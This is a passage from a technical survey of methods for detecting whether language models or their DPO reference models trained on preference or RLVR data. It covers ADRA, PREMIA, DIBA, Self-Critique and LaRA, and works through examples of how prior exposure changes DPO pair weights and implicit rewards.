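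GPT-4 was tested without such a control, and it had to tell human text from its own rewordings. Its 95% result on XSum, a news summary dataset, may therefore be too high; guided completion gave 7%. In preference data, the original response often comes from a language model too, so the control should use new responses from that model, reworded in the same way.

### Training a copy to reconstruct the text

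If a tester can download the model, there is another option. Yin, Morris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction*, train a copy of the model to rebuild the candidate texts, on the theory that it will relearn texts it has seen more easily. Their method, ADRA, works as follows:

1. Split each candidate text into a beginning and an ending.
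2. Have the copy write several continuations of the beginning, usually 32.
3. Compare each continuation with the true ending and, in most experiments, seven endings from other candidates. The reward is the highest overlap with any of them.
4. Update the copy by reinforcement learning and repeat for 30 to 200 steps.
5. Sample new continuations and use their overlap with the true ending as the membership score.

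The other endings keep the training from just teaching the copy every true ending. Ordinary fine-tuning on the candidates does teach the copy every true ending, and in a comparison on AIME problems it made detection worse as training went on. A variant, ADRA+, gives the true ending more weight if the original model's probabilities already suggest that the text was in its training data.

The table compares the AUC of ADRA+ with that of two kinds of passive test, which leave the model unchanged. One samples continuations from the original model, and the other uses its probabilities.

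| Data | How members and non-members differ | ADRA+ | Sampling | Best probability test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | Publication date | 0.784 | 0.736 | 0.633 |
| Wikipedia | Earlier or later version of an article | 0.606 | 0.543 | 0.506 |
| arXiv papers | Publication date | 0.924 | 0.815 | 0.711 |
| AIME problems | 2021–2024 or 2025 | 0.859 | 0.727 | 0.783 |
| Olympiad problems | Random split | 0.705 | 0.595 | 0.703 |
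| WildChat conversations | Included in or left out of the training mix | 0.656 | 0.569 | 0.662 |
| Aya instructions | Included in or left out of the training mix | 0.665 | 0.613 | 0.680 |

Yin and colleagues report an average gain of 10.7% over the next-best method. In these seven rows, ADRA+ beats the better passive test by only about 4 points on average. The largest gains are on data split by date, where a distribution shift may help the test. In the last three rows, the best probability test uses a comparison model, and ADRA+ does about equally well without one.

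ADRA is more promising for detecting training on paraphrases. When the model had trained on paraphrased olympiad problems and the test used the originals, ADRA reached 0.694, versus 0.601 for the comparison model. Each run used only 32 members and 32 non-members, far too few to measure how many members the method would detect at a 1% false positive rate.

ADRA's highest AUC, about 0.98, came from a Qwen model fine-tuned on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. The non-members were Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers to the same questions. A model trained on DeepSeek's reasoning should reproduce DeepSeek's style more easily even on new questions, so this result could reflect which model wrote the text as much as exposure to particular items. The chosen and rejected responses in a preference pair often come from different models too, so comparing them would have the same problem.

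### What a match or a failure shows

Reproducing a text is strong evidence of training only if a model that hadn't seen it would be very unlikely to write the same thing. Liu and colleagues' retrained models completed passages they had not seen, including a calendar, an alphabet, and a list of American presidents with their terms of office. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which repeats the experiment on OLMo 2 1B, notes that many of the passages the model could recite were software licences and other boilerplate. An invented name or an odd turn of phrase in the middle of a response is much better evidence.

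Suppose a model reproduces 1% of the items it trained on, and would reproduce one in 100,000 unseen items of the same kind. If it reproduces an item, the odds that it trained on that item become 1,000 times higher. If it doesn't, the odds fall by only about 1%, because the model fails to reproduce nearly all items, seen or unseen. An auditor who starts with a 50% belief that the model saw the item would move to 99.9% in the first case and 49.7% in the second. If the text is so predictable that the model would reproduce 0.5% of unseen items, reproducing an item only doubles the odds.

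*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) tested 11 essay-scoring judges on two public collections of student essays, one of which had been online since 2012. Each judge received the first 150 words of up to 50 essays per collection and continued them. The test flagged a judge if its overlap with the real essays was more than three standard deviations above its overlap with synthetic essays generated after the judges' training. It flagged none of the 22 combinations of judge and collection, but Sunkavalli did not treat this as proof that the judges had never seen the essays.

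Sunkavalli concludes only that the test found no detectable verbatim memorization, and calls such probes "weak detectors". The controls may also have made the test less sensitive, since a synthetic essay is probably easier for a language model to continue than a student's. The test covered only the essays, so it could not show whether a judge had seen the human scores. Shi and colleagues also found that prompt-based tests performed near chance on OLMo 2, which is another reason not to treat a negative result as strong evidence that a model has not seen the data.

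A model's failure to reproduce the data is more informative if the test is known to work on similar data. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed over half of the MATH-500 questions but none of the 100 LiveMathBench questions, so it can't have memorized both sets equally well. It could still have seen the LiveMathBench questions once without being able to recite them.

### Probing a preference pair

Each part of a preference pair needs its own probe.

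| Part | What the model receives | Control | What an exact match suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The first 60% of the prompt | New prompts from the same source | The model has seen the prompt |
| Chosen response | The prompt and the first half of the response | New responses to the same prompt by the same writer | The model has seen this response, but perhaps not the label |
| Rejected response | The prompt and the first half of the response | New responses to the same prompt by the same writer | The model has seen this response, but perhaps not the label |
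| Label | The prompt and both complete responses, in both orders | Judges released before the dataset | Very little, for a single pair |

Short prompts make poor tests because almost any model will complete "Why is the sky" with "blue". Responses are longer, but a model that wrote a response may write it again without having trained on it. For instance, Llama 3.1 405B wrote the responses in Magpie Ultra, so a match would be weak evidence that Llama had trained on the dataset. After DPO, a failure to reproduce the rejected response is especially weak evidence that the model has not seen it, because DPO trains the policy to favour the chosen response over the rejected one.

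Auditors can also prompt the model without giving it any text from the dataset. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) prompts models repeatedly with only the special markers of the chat format, then uses an embedding model to find each output's closest match in the published post-training data. Many outputs were verbatim or very close copies. An auditor could search a preference dataset for similar matches, though a match in meaning alone would not show that the model had seen that particular response.

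The label is the hardest part to test, because a good judge will often get it right without having seen it. Guided instruction and the quiz don't help as designed, because guided instruction puts any label in the prompt and the quiz attaches the correct label to every reworded option. If the dataset stores a written justification with each label, the auditor can give the model the start of that text and ask it to complete the rest. An exact match on a long, unusual justification would be good evidence that the model had seen the annotation as well as the responses.

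## Tests for data used in preference training or reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of the responses in its training data, so tests based on probability are suited to detecting those responses. DPO and reinforcement learning optimise other quantities, so a test that works after supervised fine-tuning may miss data used with either method.

DPO trains on the gap between two responses. A training step on one pair moves the policy in the direction

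β · σ(−m) · [ ∇ log π(y⁺|x) − ∇ log π(y⁻|x) ]

where m is the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. Both responses can become less probable, as long as the rejected one falls further. Suppose the reference model gives the scattering answer a log-probability of −45 and the ocean answer −50, and DPO moves them to −46 and −56. With β at 0.1, m rises from 0 to 0.5 and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.47, so the training has worked. But a test that looks for unusually probable text would find the chosen response less suspicious than before.

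The factor σ(−m) starts at 0.5 and drops to 0.02 when m reaches 4, so DPO almost stops learning from a pair once the policy ranks it confidently.

In reinforcement learning from preferences, the policy may never train on either stored response, because it learns from the reward model's scores for its own answers.

### PREMIA: scoring both responses

Feng and colleagues designed a membership test for preference data called PREMIA. For a single response, it uses the likelihood ratio described earlier, preferably with the checkpoint from which preference training started as the comparison model:

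ρ(y) = π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)

A high ratio suggests that the model trained on y as a chosen response, and a low ratio suggests that it trained on y as a rejected one. For a whole pair, the score is the difference:

Δρ = ρ(y⁺) − ρ(y⁻)

Since the implicit reward is β log ρ, this is nearly the gap that DPO trains. However, PREMIA subtracts the ratios themselves, not their logarithms, which gives most of the weight to whichever response gained probability. In the example above, the ratios are e⁻¹ and e⁻⁶, so Δρ is only 0.37 although the gap between the responses grew by 5 nats. An unseen pair would score 1.72 if its chosen response gained 1 nat and its rejected response did not change. Subtracting logarithms would give 5 for the first pair and 1 for the unseen pair, which is the correct ranking.

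### The argument that DPO exposes more than PPO

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the reinforcement-learning algorithm developers traditionally use with a reward model. Feng and colleagues give a two-part formal argument that DPO leaves preference data more exposed than PPO does, because DPO trains the final model directly on the pairs.

The first part compares upper limits on how far each policy can fall short of the best achievable reward. On the training pairs, the limit for DPO includes only the error in the learned reward, while the limit for PPO also includes an error from estimating the distribution of responses. On new data, DPO has the looser limit. Feng and colleagues interpret this as a tendency to overfit. But a tighter limit doesn't prove that the actual shortfall is smaller.

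The second part uses an earlier result about the best possible membership test. If an item is equally likely to be a member or a non-member, the probability that it is a member depends on

σ( (τ − ℓ) / T )

where ℓ is the model's loss on the item, τ is a threshold that reflects how hard the item is, and T reflects the randomness of training. If τ is constant, a lower loss means greater exposure. DPO minimises the loss on the stored responses directly, so its loss should be at least as low as PPO's.

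This conclusion requires both algorithms to reach their global optimum and ignores the KL penalty by setting β to zero. That is an awkward simplification, since the DPO loss with β at zero is 0.69 for every policy. Feng and colleagues also derive a result without the constant threshold, but it assumes that the losses on different training items are independent and identically distributed. It gives a lower limit for the expression inside σ:

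log[ 1 − (1 − 1/(nα))ⁿ ] − ℓ/T

Here n is the number of training items, and a smaller α means stronger overfitting. They conclude that smaller datasets carry a higher risk. The effect is tiny, though. With α at 0.5, increasing n from 10 to 1,000 lowers the first term only from −0.11 to −0.15. The whole limit is also always negative, so it never guarantees better than even odds of membership. The theory makes the claim about DPO plausible, but support for it has to come from the experiments.

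### What PREMIA found

Feng and colleagues tested PREMIA on two datasets. Each Stack Exchange example has a question and two human answers, and the answer with more votes is the chosen response. The IMDB pairs come from film reviews, and the chosen response is the more positive one. The table shows AUCs with the SFT model as the comparison model.

| Model and dataset | Chosen response, DPO | Rejected response, DPO | Pair, DPO | Pair, PPO |
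|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, Stack Exchange | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.52 |
| GPT-2 XL, Stack Exchange | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.52 |
| Mistral-7B, IMDB | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| OpenLLaMA 7B, IMDB | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| GPT-2 (smallest), IMDB | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.55 |

The Stack Exchange result is strong, and differences between the member and non-member texts probably don't explain it. The same score gave 0.52 for Mistral after PPO and 0.55 for the SFT model before any preference training. If those differences were enough to identify members, both figures should have been higher too.

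The size of the gap between DPO and PPO is less certain. The DPO runs used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁴, about nine times the PPO rate, so some of the difference may come from how much each method changed the model. PPO did train the model, since the reward model scored the PPO model's responses higher than the DPO model's.

On IMDB, Mistral learned to tell chosen from rejected responses with over 90% accuracy in the first fifth of a pass through the data. Feng and colleagues suggest the task is easy enough for large models to generalize instead of memorizing. This fits the DPO formula, since a general preference for positive reviews raises m on seen and unseen pairs alike, and after that the individual pairs have little effect. A preference dataset with an obvious rule may therefore be hard to detect even when a model has trained on all of it.

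PREMIA also worked on Stack Exchange with a less suitable comparison model. When Feng and colleagues tested OpenLLaMA 3B against the 7B version, the pair AUC fell from 0.93 to 0.86, and when they tested the 7B version against the 3B, it fell from 0.91 to 0.88. On IMDB, both combinations stayed near 0.51. The two models belong to the same family, so these results are weak evidence of how PREMIA would perform with comparison models from other developers.

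### Why detection on OLMo 2 looks so much weaker

Tests on the OLMo models have found much weaker traces of post-training data. Shi and colleagues built a DPO test set for OLMo 2 from UltraFeedback-style pairs with WildChat prompts, and matched the vocabulary of members and non-members so closely that a classifier given only the text had an AUC of 0.49. Their best method overall divides a text's loss by its length after file compression. Its AUC averaged 0.67 on post-training data, but this average includes mathematics, which is easier to detect, so the figure for DPO pairs alone is probably lower. The DPO set is also small, with 113 members and 113 non-members for the 1B model, so guessing would often produce an AUC anywhere from 0.43 to 0.57.

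These results don't contradict PREMIA's, because the same kind of test is also weak on Feng and colleagues' models. On the chosen Stack Exchange responses, the compression method had an AUC of only 0.54 for Mistral-7B after DPO, and the other standard tests reached at most 0.60. One of them, which used GPT-2 as a comparison model, reached only 0.57. Comparing with Mistral's own pre-trained version raised the AUC to 0.77, using the SFT model raised it to 0.80, and scoring the pair raised it to 0.93. Most of the difference between the two studies could therefore come from the tests they used.

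The training also differed in ways that could matter:

| Difference | PREMIA on Stack Exchange | Tests on OLMo 2 | Evidence that it matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the test scores | Both responses together | One text at a time | Tested on Mistral: 0.80 for the chosen response, 0.93 for the pair |
| Starting model | SFT model used for comparison | Not used by the best test | Tested on Mistral: at most 0.60 without it, 0.80 with it |
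| Passes over the pairs | Three | One, in the 1B recipe | Untested for DPO |
| Size of the preference data | 80,000 items | 371,767 pairs, in the 1B recipe | Untested |
| Training after DPO | None | Reinforcement learning | Untested for DPO pairs |

More passes would probably strengthen the trace, as they do in pre-training and supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Feng and colleagues had also trained their models for two passes on the chosen responses during SFT, before DPO began. Comparing with the SFT model should remove much of that effect, because it was trained on the same responses, but the repetition may still have made the pairs easier to learn.

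OLMo 2's SFT checkpoint and preference pairs are public, so an auditor could run the pair score on that checkpoint and measure how much of the difference comes from the test. Until someone does, 0.93 is best read as what a test can achieve under favourable conditions, and a weak single-text result is best treated as poor evidence that a model has not trained on a pair.

### Earlier work on memorized code

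The first detailed measurements of memorization in preference training came from code completion. In *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*, Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024) tracked training data through each stage of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in Gemini Nano-1, a model with 1.8 billion parameters. They gave the model the beginning of a training example and had it complete the code. They counted the example as memorized if the model's output was within 10% of the original in edit distance and the output of a control model that had not seen the example was not. The comparison with the control excludes completions that are easy to guess, such as a closing bracket.

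Pappu and colleagues tested whether private details could pass through a reward model to the policy. They put 100 invented file paths, such as one containing the name Megan Collins, into 1,489 code examples, with each path appearing in about 15. They labelled these examples as good completions. If the reward model had learned to favour the paths, reinforcement learning might have taught the policy to write them.

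"Measuring Memorization in RLHF for Code Completion" reports that the final policy rarely memorized data used only to train the reward model. It could memorize examples used for reinforcement learning, but the risk was low and depended on the training settings. Most examples memorized during supervised fine-tuning, however, stayed memorized afterwards. Training directly on preferences with identity preference optimization (IPO), a method related to DPO, led to more memorization than RLHF. Experiments with the 2B and 7B versions of Google's Gemma supported this.

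These results agree with those of Feng and colleagues about which method exposes more, but they concern near-verbatim copying, which is a much stronger trace than a change in probability. They also concern only the policy. The reward model may still have memorized its training pairs, so an auditor who suspects this should test the reward model itself.

### Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards

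Many recent models also go through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer, for instance by comparing it with the correct answer to a math problem. This training uses prompts and sometimes reference answers, but no preferences. Detecting this training can show that a reference model or judge has trained on a prompt from a preference dataset, but not that it has seen the two responses or the label.

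In *From Representation to Readout*, Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how much weaker the trace of the training data is after RLVR than after supervised training. They chose 128 MATH-500 problems that Qwen2-7B solved in some but not all of 32 attempts, and trained on half of them, the members. They trained one copy of the model with SFT on the members' written solutions, and another with RLVR on the same problems mixed with 576 others. The RLVR reward was for a correct final answer, with a small bonus for its format. The table shows how well the loss on the written solution separated members from non-members.

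| Exposure | AUC after SFT | AUC after RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.491 | 0.491 |
| One pass | 0.661 | 0.493 |
| Two passes | 0.908 | 0.494 |

Two passes of RLVR changed the model, raising its loss on the written solutions by 0.56 nats, but the rise was almost the same for members and non-members. Accuracy rose from 14.1% to 17.0% on members and fell from 13.2% to 8.8% on non-members. The gap grew from 0.9 to 8.2 percentage points, though with only 64 problems in each group, the 95% confidence interval is 0.8 to 15.9 points.

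Dai and colleagues attribute the missing trace to the reward, which never uses the written solution. Reinforcement learning can leave a trace in the model's probabilities when the reward depends on the text. They found one with ADRA, the reconstruction method described earlier, which rewards a model for reproducing the candidate text. A loss-test score near 0.5 is therefore very weak evidence that a model has not trained on a prompt through RLVR, so an auditor has to look at how the model behaves on that prompt.

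### Comparing behaviour before and after

*Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* does this with a method called DIBA, short for Divergence-in-Behavior Auditing. It works as follows:

1. Sample eight answers to the prompt from the trained model and eight from its checkpoint before RLVR.
2. Calculate the share of correct answers for each model.
3. Measure how far the trained model's token probabilities have moved away from the earlier checkpoint's on its own answers.
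4. Give these measurements to a classifier trained on prompts whose membership is known.

The experiments used the 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct and two training algorithms, GRPO and its variant DAPO. On competition mathematics, DIBA had AUCs of 0.71 and 0.75 after GRPO, and 0.84 and 0.82 after DAPO. Likelihood-based tests reached at most 0.65, even when they scored answers written by the trained model.

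DIBA works mainly on prompts from which the model was still learning. GRPO samples a group of answers and gives each one an advantage, which determines how strongly training reinforces or discourages it:

A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If six of eight answers to a prompt are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. If all eight are correct, every advantage is zero and the prompt provides no training signal about the task. DIBA's AUC was 0.53 on prompts that the 7B model always solved both before and after GRPO, 0.66 on prompts it never solved, and 0.88 on the rest. The near-chance result on always-solved prompts seriously limits DIBA's use for auditing strong models, which already solve many of the prompts in older datasets.

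The main results also come from favourable conditions. A full training run made 60 passes over the prompts, and DIBA performed near chance early in training. The classifier learned from labelled members and non-members of the same run, which an outside auditor would rarely have. Classifiers trained on one model size often worked on the other, but they transferred less well between GRPO and DAPO. The reported detection rates of 7% to 15% at a 0.1% false-positive rate are less precise than they sound, because with only 508 prompts, a 0.1% false-positive rate effectively means no false positives.

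DIBA needs a way to check whether an answer is correct. An auditor can reimplement such a check for mathematics, but there is no equivalent check for preference prompts for advice or stories. The method therefore doesn't apply directly to most preference data.

### Asking for a different answer

In *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2025), Tao, Wang and colleagues proposed a test that needs neither the earlier checkpoint nor a way to check answers. Reinforcement learning tends to narrow a model's answers to a few reliable lines of reasoning. Their method, Self-Critique, assumes that the model is less able to depart from these on prompts it has trained on. The tester has the model answer a question, then shows it that answer and asks for a different approach.

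For each answer, the tester records the entropy at every token, which measures how uncertain the model was about what to write next. This gives two sequences of numbers, E₁ and E₂. The score is

cos(E₁, E₂) · (length of the shorter answer / length of the longer answer)

where cos is the cosine similarity after padding the shorter sequence with zeros. A high score means that the model's uncertainty followed a similar pattern both times, which counts as evidence of training. The tester needs token probabilities, but the three most likely tokens at each step are enough for nearly the same result.

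Tao and colleagues added known problems to the reinforcement-learning data of several models. The average AUC was 0.70 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 0.64 for DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct, 0.74 for Qwen2.5-7B-Math and 0.62 for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Standard likelihood tests mostly had AUCs close to 0.5. But the test sets were very small, with 15 members and 15 non-members for each year of the AIME mathematics exam and 50 of each for the logic puzzles. With 15 of each, guessing gives an AUC between about 0.29 and 0.71 in 95% of cases, so the 0.72 that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached on both AIME sets is barely outside that range.

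Pre-training exposure can also hide the effect. On GSM8K problems, many of which were probably in the pre-training data, the AUC for a 0.5B Qwen model was only 0.59. It rose to 0.88 on the 10% of problems with the weakest signs of pre-training exposure, compared with 0.54 on a random 10%.

The most relevant result for preference data is that Self-Critique had an AUC of 0.62 on Llama 3 8B Instruct after training on UltraFeedback, with both DPO and PPO. The prompts apparently left a similar, weak trace under both methods, even though PREMIA found a large difference between them. PREMIA tests for the stored responses, which PPO never shows the policy, while Self-Critique measures only how the model answers the prompt. A PREMIA score near 0.5 after PPO therefore doesn't mean that the prompts left no trace.

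*Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) uses the same narrowing but needs only text. It samples several answers to a prompt and measures the edit distances between them, since answers to a training prompt should be more alike. Answers to unseen prompts also converged somewhat, so the auditor needs unseen prompts for comparison.

### LaRA and a failed replication

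In *LaRA*, Gwak, Kwak and colleagues (2026) examined the model's internal representations instead of its output. They made several questions similar to the original and removed key information from all of them. They then measured how strongly the removal changed the representations in each layer, whether the changes pointed in a common direction, and how much the representations varied when they reworded the blanked question. LaRA compares these measurements with values from questions known to be unseen, then averages the results into one score.

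The table shows the AUCs of Self-Critique and a plain perplexity test on the same questions, for three published models trained with reinforcement learning.

| Model | LaRA | Self-Critique | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| EURUS-2-7B-PRIME | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| LIMR | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.73 |
| Olmo-3.1-7B-RL-Zero-Math | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.49 |

Self-Critique did no better than guessing on two of the three models. The models and questions differed from those in the original experiments, so this was not an exact replication, but an auditor would also be using the method on new models and questions. Its result was also unstable. When Gwak and colleagues trained the EURUS model further on data that included the members, Self-Critique's AUC fell from 0.70 to 0.58 after one pass, then rose to 0.78 after the next.

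LaRA's results are hard to interpret. For each model, the members were 30 olympiad problems from its training data and the non-members were 30 problems from the 2026 AIME. The two groups differ in source and date, so LaRA may have detected a distribution shift. Perplexity also reached an AUC of 0.73 on LIMR, although RLVR left no member-specific trace in likelihood in Dai and colleagues' controlled experiment, which makes a distribution shift more likely. Nor did LaRA's AUC on LIMR rise steadily with more exposure. Over two further passes, it fell from 0.80 to 0.72 and then rose to 0.81. Randomly splitting problems from one source into members and non-members would show how much of the 0.80 comes from training.

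## How a reference model's earlier exposure changes DPO training

If the reference model has already seen a preference pair, this can change how strongly the pair affects the policy during DPO. Hidden exposure can distort that effect, but some developers expose the reference model on purpose because it seems to help.

### The weight of each pair

The factor σ(−m) in the DPO gradient, which comes from the slope of the loss −log σ(m), acts as a weight on each pair. To separate out the reference model's part, let Δ be the policy's log-ratio for a pair, meaning the log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, and let Δ_ref be the same quantity under the reference model. Then m = β(Δ − Δ_ref), and the weight is

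w = σ( β(Δ_ref − Δ) )

In the first worked example with the sky question, the reference model's log-ratio is 5 and the policy's is 12, so with β at 0.1 the weight is σ(−0.7), or 0.33. Rafailov and colleagues found that training without this weight could make a model degenerate.

*Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) describes the reference model's part of the loss as a constant offset for each pair. Exposure changes this offset, Δ_ref, which usually rises if the reference model trained on the chosen response and usually falls if it trained on the rejected one. If it trained on both, the two changes partly or fully cancel.

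### One exposed model or two different models

The table shows the weight at the start of training for β = 0.1. This assumes that a model that has seen neither response gives both the same probability, and that exposure to one response adds 20 nats to that response's log-probability.

| Exposure before DPO | Δ | Δ_ref | Weight | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Policy and reference are the same model, which saw the chosen response | 20 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
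| Only the reference model saw the chosen response | 0 | 20 | 0.88 | 2.13 |
| Only the reference model saw the rejected response | 0 | −20 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Only the policy saw the chosen response | 20 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.13 |

The policy usually starts as a copy of the reference model. When it does, every pair starts with the same weight and loss, whether or not the model has already seen it, so the first loss values can't be used to detect overlap between the preference data and the model's earlier training data.

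The exposure still matters later. Suppose the shared starting model saw the rejected response, so that both log-ratios start at −20. The policy has to gain 20 nats before it gives the two responses equal probability, and by then the loss on that pair has already fallen from 0.69 to 0.13. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) gives a theorem about this dependence. In the notation used here, the policy ranks the pair correctly only when its loss L on that pair satisfies

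L < log(1 + exp(βΔ_ref))

DPO training must therefore reach a very low loss to reverse even a mild ranking error in the reference model. The paper found that the pairs a trained policy ranked correctly tended to be those its reference model had already ranked correctly.

A low loss can hide this because DPO rewards an improvement over the reference model. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that a policy can rank two responses correctly by implicit reward and still assign the rejected one a higher probability. In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) measured both rankings on validation pairs from UltraFeedback. For a fine-tuned Mistral 7B trained with β at 0.1, the implicit rewards ranked 71.8% of pairs correctly, but the policy's own probabilities ranked only 49.5% correctly. Lowering β to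 0.005 raised the accuracy of the policy's probabilities to 70.4% but reduced the model's score on a chat benchmark.

When the reference is a different model from the policy, exposure changes the pairs' weights from the first step. In the table, a pair has about seven times as much weight if the reference model was trained on its chosen response as it does if the model was trained on its rejected response. The last row could arise if a developer fine-tuned the policy on the chosen responses but used an older checkpoint as the reference model. DPO would then treat those pairs as mostly learned. All these effects depend on β, and when β is 0.01, a 20-nat tilt changes the weight only to 0.55 or 0.45.

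### When the weight falls too early

Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, use "premature satisfaction" to describe DPO reducing a pair's gradient weight before the policy prefers the chosen response. In their example, β is 1, and the log-ratio of the chosen to the rejected response is −3 for the reference model and −1 for the policy. The policy still gives the rejected response a higher probability, but the pair's weight has already dropped to 0.12 because the policy favors the rejected response less than the reference model does.

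A reference model can give the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one without having seen it. Yuan and colleagues calculated log-ratios on UltraFeedback for three models based on Llama 3 8B. Even the best of them, which had already gone through preference training, gave the rejected response a higher probability in about 45% of pairs. Length probably explains part of this, since the total log-probability of a response falls with every token. A much higher probability for one response is therefore poor evidence of exposure.

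Their fix, HyPO, replaces Δ_ref with zero whenever it is negative. In one comparison on Llama 3 8B, this raised the share of evaluation pairs that the policy's own probabilities ranked correctly from 55.9% to 60.4%. HyPO would also remove the low weights caused by exposure to rejected responses, but not the high weights caused by exposure to chosen ones. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that it also removes a protection against wrong labels. When a pair is mislabeled and the reference model ranks it correctly, standard DPO gives that pair less weight.

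Another remedy is to update the reference model during training. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) considers training in stages, where a fixed reference model may give the chosen responses of a later stage almost no probability. The policy soon favors those responses much more strongly than the reference does, and the gradient vanishes. Updating the reference keeps the gap between the two models moderate, but if the new reference is a recent copy of the policy, it has also trained on the earlier pairs.

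### A worked example with implicit rewards

Exposure also changes what the implicit rewards appear to show about a finished policy. The following numbers are illustrative, because the size of the effect comes from an experiment on documents, not preference pairs.

Suppose that, measured against a reference model that has seen neither response, a policy gives the chosen response an implicit reward 1.1 higher than the rejected one. Since σ(1.1) is 0.75, this corresponds to a 75% preference for the chosen response. Now replace the reference model with a version that trained once on the chosen response, which has 500 tokens. If its log-probability rises by 0.022 nats per token, the average effect of one exposure that Banaei and colleagues measured in OLMo 2 1B, the total increase is

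500 × 0.022 = 11 nats

With β at 0.1, this lowers the implicit reward of the chosen response by 1.1. The two rewards are now equal, so the implied preference for the chosen response falls from 75% to 50%, although the policy hasn't changed.

| What the reference model saw | Change in chosen reward | Change in rejected reward | Preference implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither response | 0 | 0 | 75% |
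| Chosen response, 500 tokens | −1.1 | 0 | 50% |
| Rejected response, 500 tokens | 0 | −1.1 | 90% |
| Both, 500 tokens each | −1.1 | −1.1 | 75% |
| Both, chosen 500 tokens, rejected 300 | −1.1 | −0.66 | 66% |

If the reference model saw both responses equally and they have the same length, the changes cancel. If one response is longer, the same gain per token adds up to more for that response, and part of the error remains.

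In a new DPO run, the same 11 nats would raise the pair's starting weight from 0.5 to 0.75 if the policy had seen neither response and started with the log-ratio that the reference model had before its exposure. The policy would also have to gain 11 more nats on that pair to reach the same loss.

The real effect could be smaller or larger. The 0.022 figure was measured just after mid-training, but a DPO reference model has usually also gone through supervised fine-tuning. Banaei and colleagues found an effect of 0.0155 after fine-tuning, which would make the 75% preference appear to be 58%. Repetition increases the effect. At the 0.08 nats per token measured for four copies, the implicit reward would fall by 4. The effect also varied considerably between documents, so the shift for a single pair could be much larger or have the opposite sign.

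Some of the change could cancel even if the reference model had seen only one of the responses, because training on a text can also make similar texts more probable. A gain that both responses share cancels when they are compared if they have similar lengths.

These errors matter most when developers use implicit rewards to label new data. In iterative DPO, the policy writes new responses, a reward model picks the better and worse ones, and training continues on these pairs. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) compared implicit rewards with a separately trained reward model for this labeling. After two rounds, a small Gemma model had a win rate of 11.1% on a chat benchmark with the implicit reward and 13.9% with the separate reward model. Across five kinds of unfamiliar data, the implicit reward's accuracy was on average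 3% lower, and at most 7% lower, than the separate model's. Lin and colleagues note that they couldn't control for the models' undisclosed pre-training data. Earlier exposure may therefore have contributed to these gaps, but the experiments did not test this.

### Reference models trained on the pairs on purpose

In an early example of deliberate exposure, Rafailov and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B on the chosen responses in Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, then ran DPO from this substitute reference model. The dataset has 170,000 dialogues with responses from an unknown language model, and they intended the fine-tuning to bring the reference model closer to that model.

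GPT-4 preferred the resulting policy's answers to the chosen responses in the test data more often than not, so DPO can work with an exposed reference model. The experiment didn't include an unexposed reference model for comparison, so we can't tell whether exposure helped. The policy started from the same fine-tuned model, so all the weights would have begun at 0.5.

Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-DPO*, came closer to measuring the effect of exposure itself. Their method has three steps:

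1. Train the initial policy on the preference pairs, using DPO or SimPO, a related method that needs no reference model.
2. Keep the trained model as the reference model.
3. Go back to the initial policy and train it with DPO on the same pairs, using the new reference model.

The reference model has now been trained on every labeled pair. It usually has a higher log-ratio than the initial policy on pairs that the first run learned well, so those pairs get more weight. Pairs that the first run failed to learn, or that conflict with the rest of the data, get less weight.

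Across four Llama and Qwen models, Pre-DPO raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by an average of 2.5 points. In this benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to about 800 prompts with its own, and the length-controlled score corrects for the judge's bias towards long answers. The extra training alone doesn't explain the gain, since with Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, standard DPO scored 36.3 after one pass and 35.2 after two, while Pre-DPO scored 39.3.

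Pan and colleagues tested whether the reference model needs to be trained on the same pairs as the policy. They randomly split UltraFeedback into two halves and trained a reference model on each. They then used each reference model to train a fine-tuned Qwen2.5 3B on each half. The table shows the length-controlled win rates.

| Pairs used to train the policy | Standard DPO | Reference trained on the other half | Reference trained on the same half |
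|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 11.6 | 12.9 | 13.9 |
| Second half | 13.9 | 13.8 | 14.1 |

On the first half, exposure to the same pairs accounted for 1.0 point of the 2.3-point gain. The rest also appeared with a reference model that had never seen the pairs. On the second half, exposure added only 0.3 points, and the total gain over standard DPO was 0.2 points. Pan and colleagues conclude that these reference models work better on data they have already seen.

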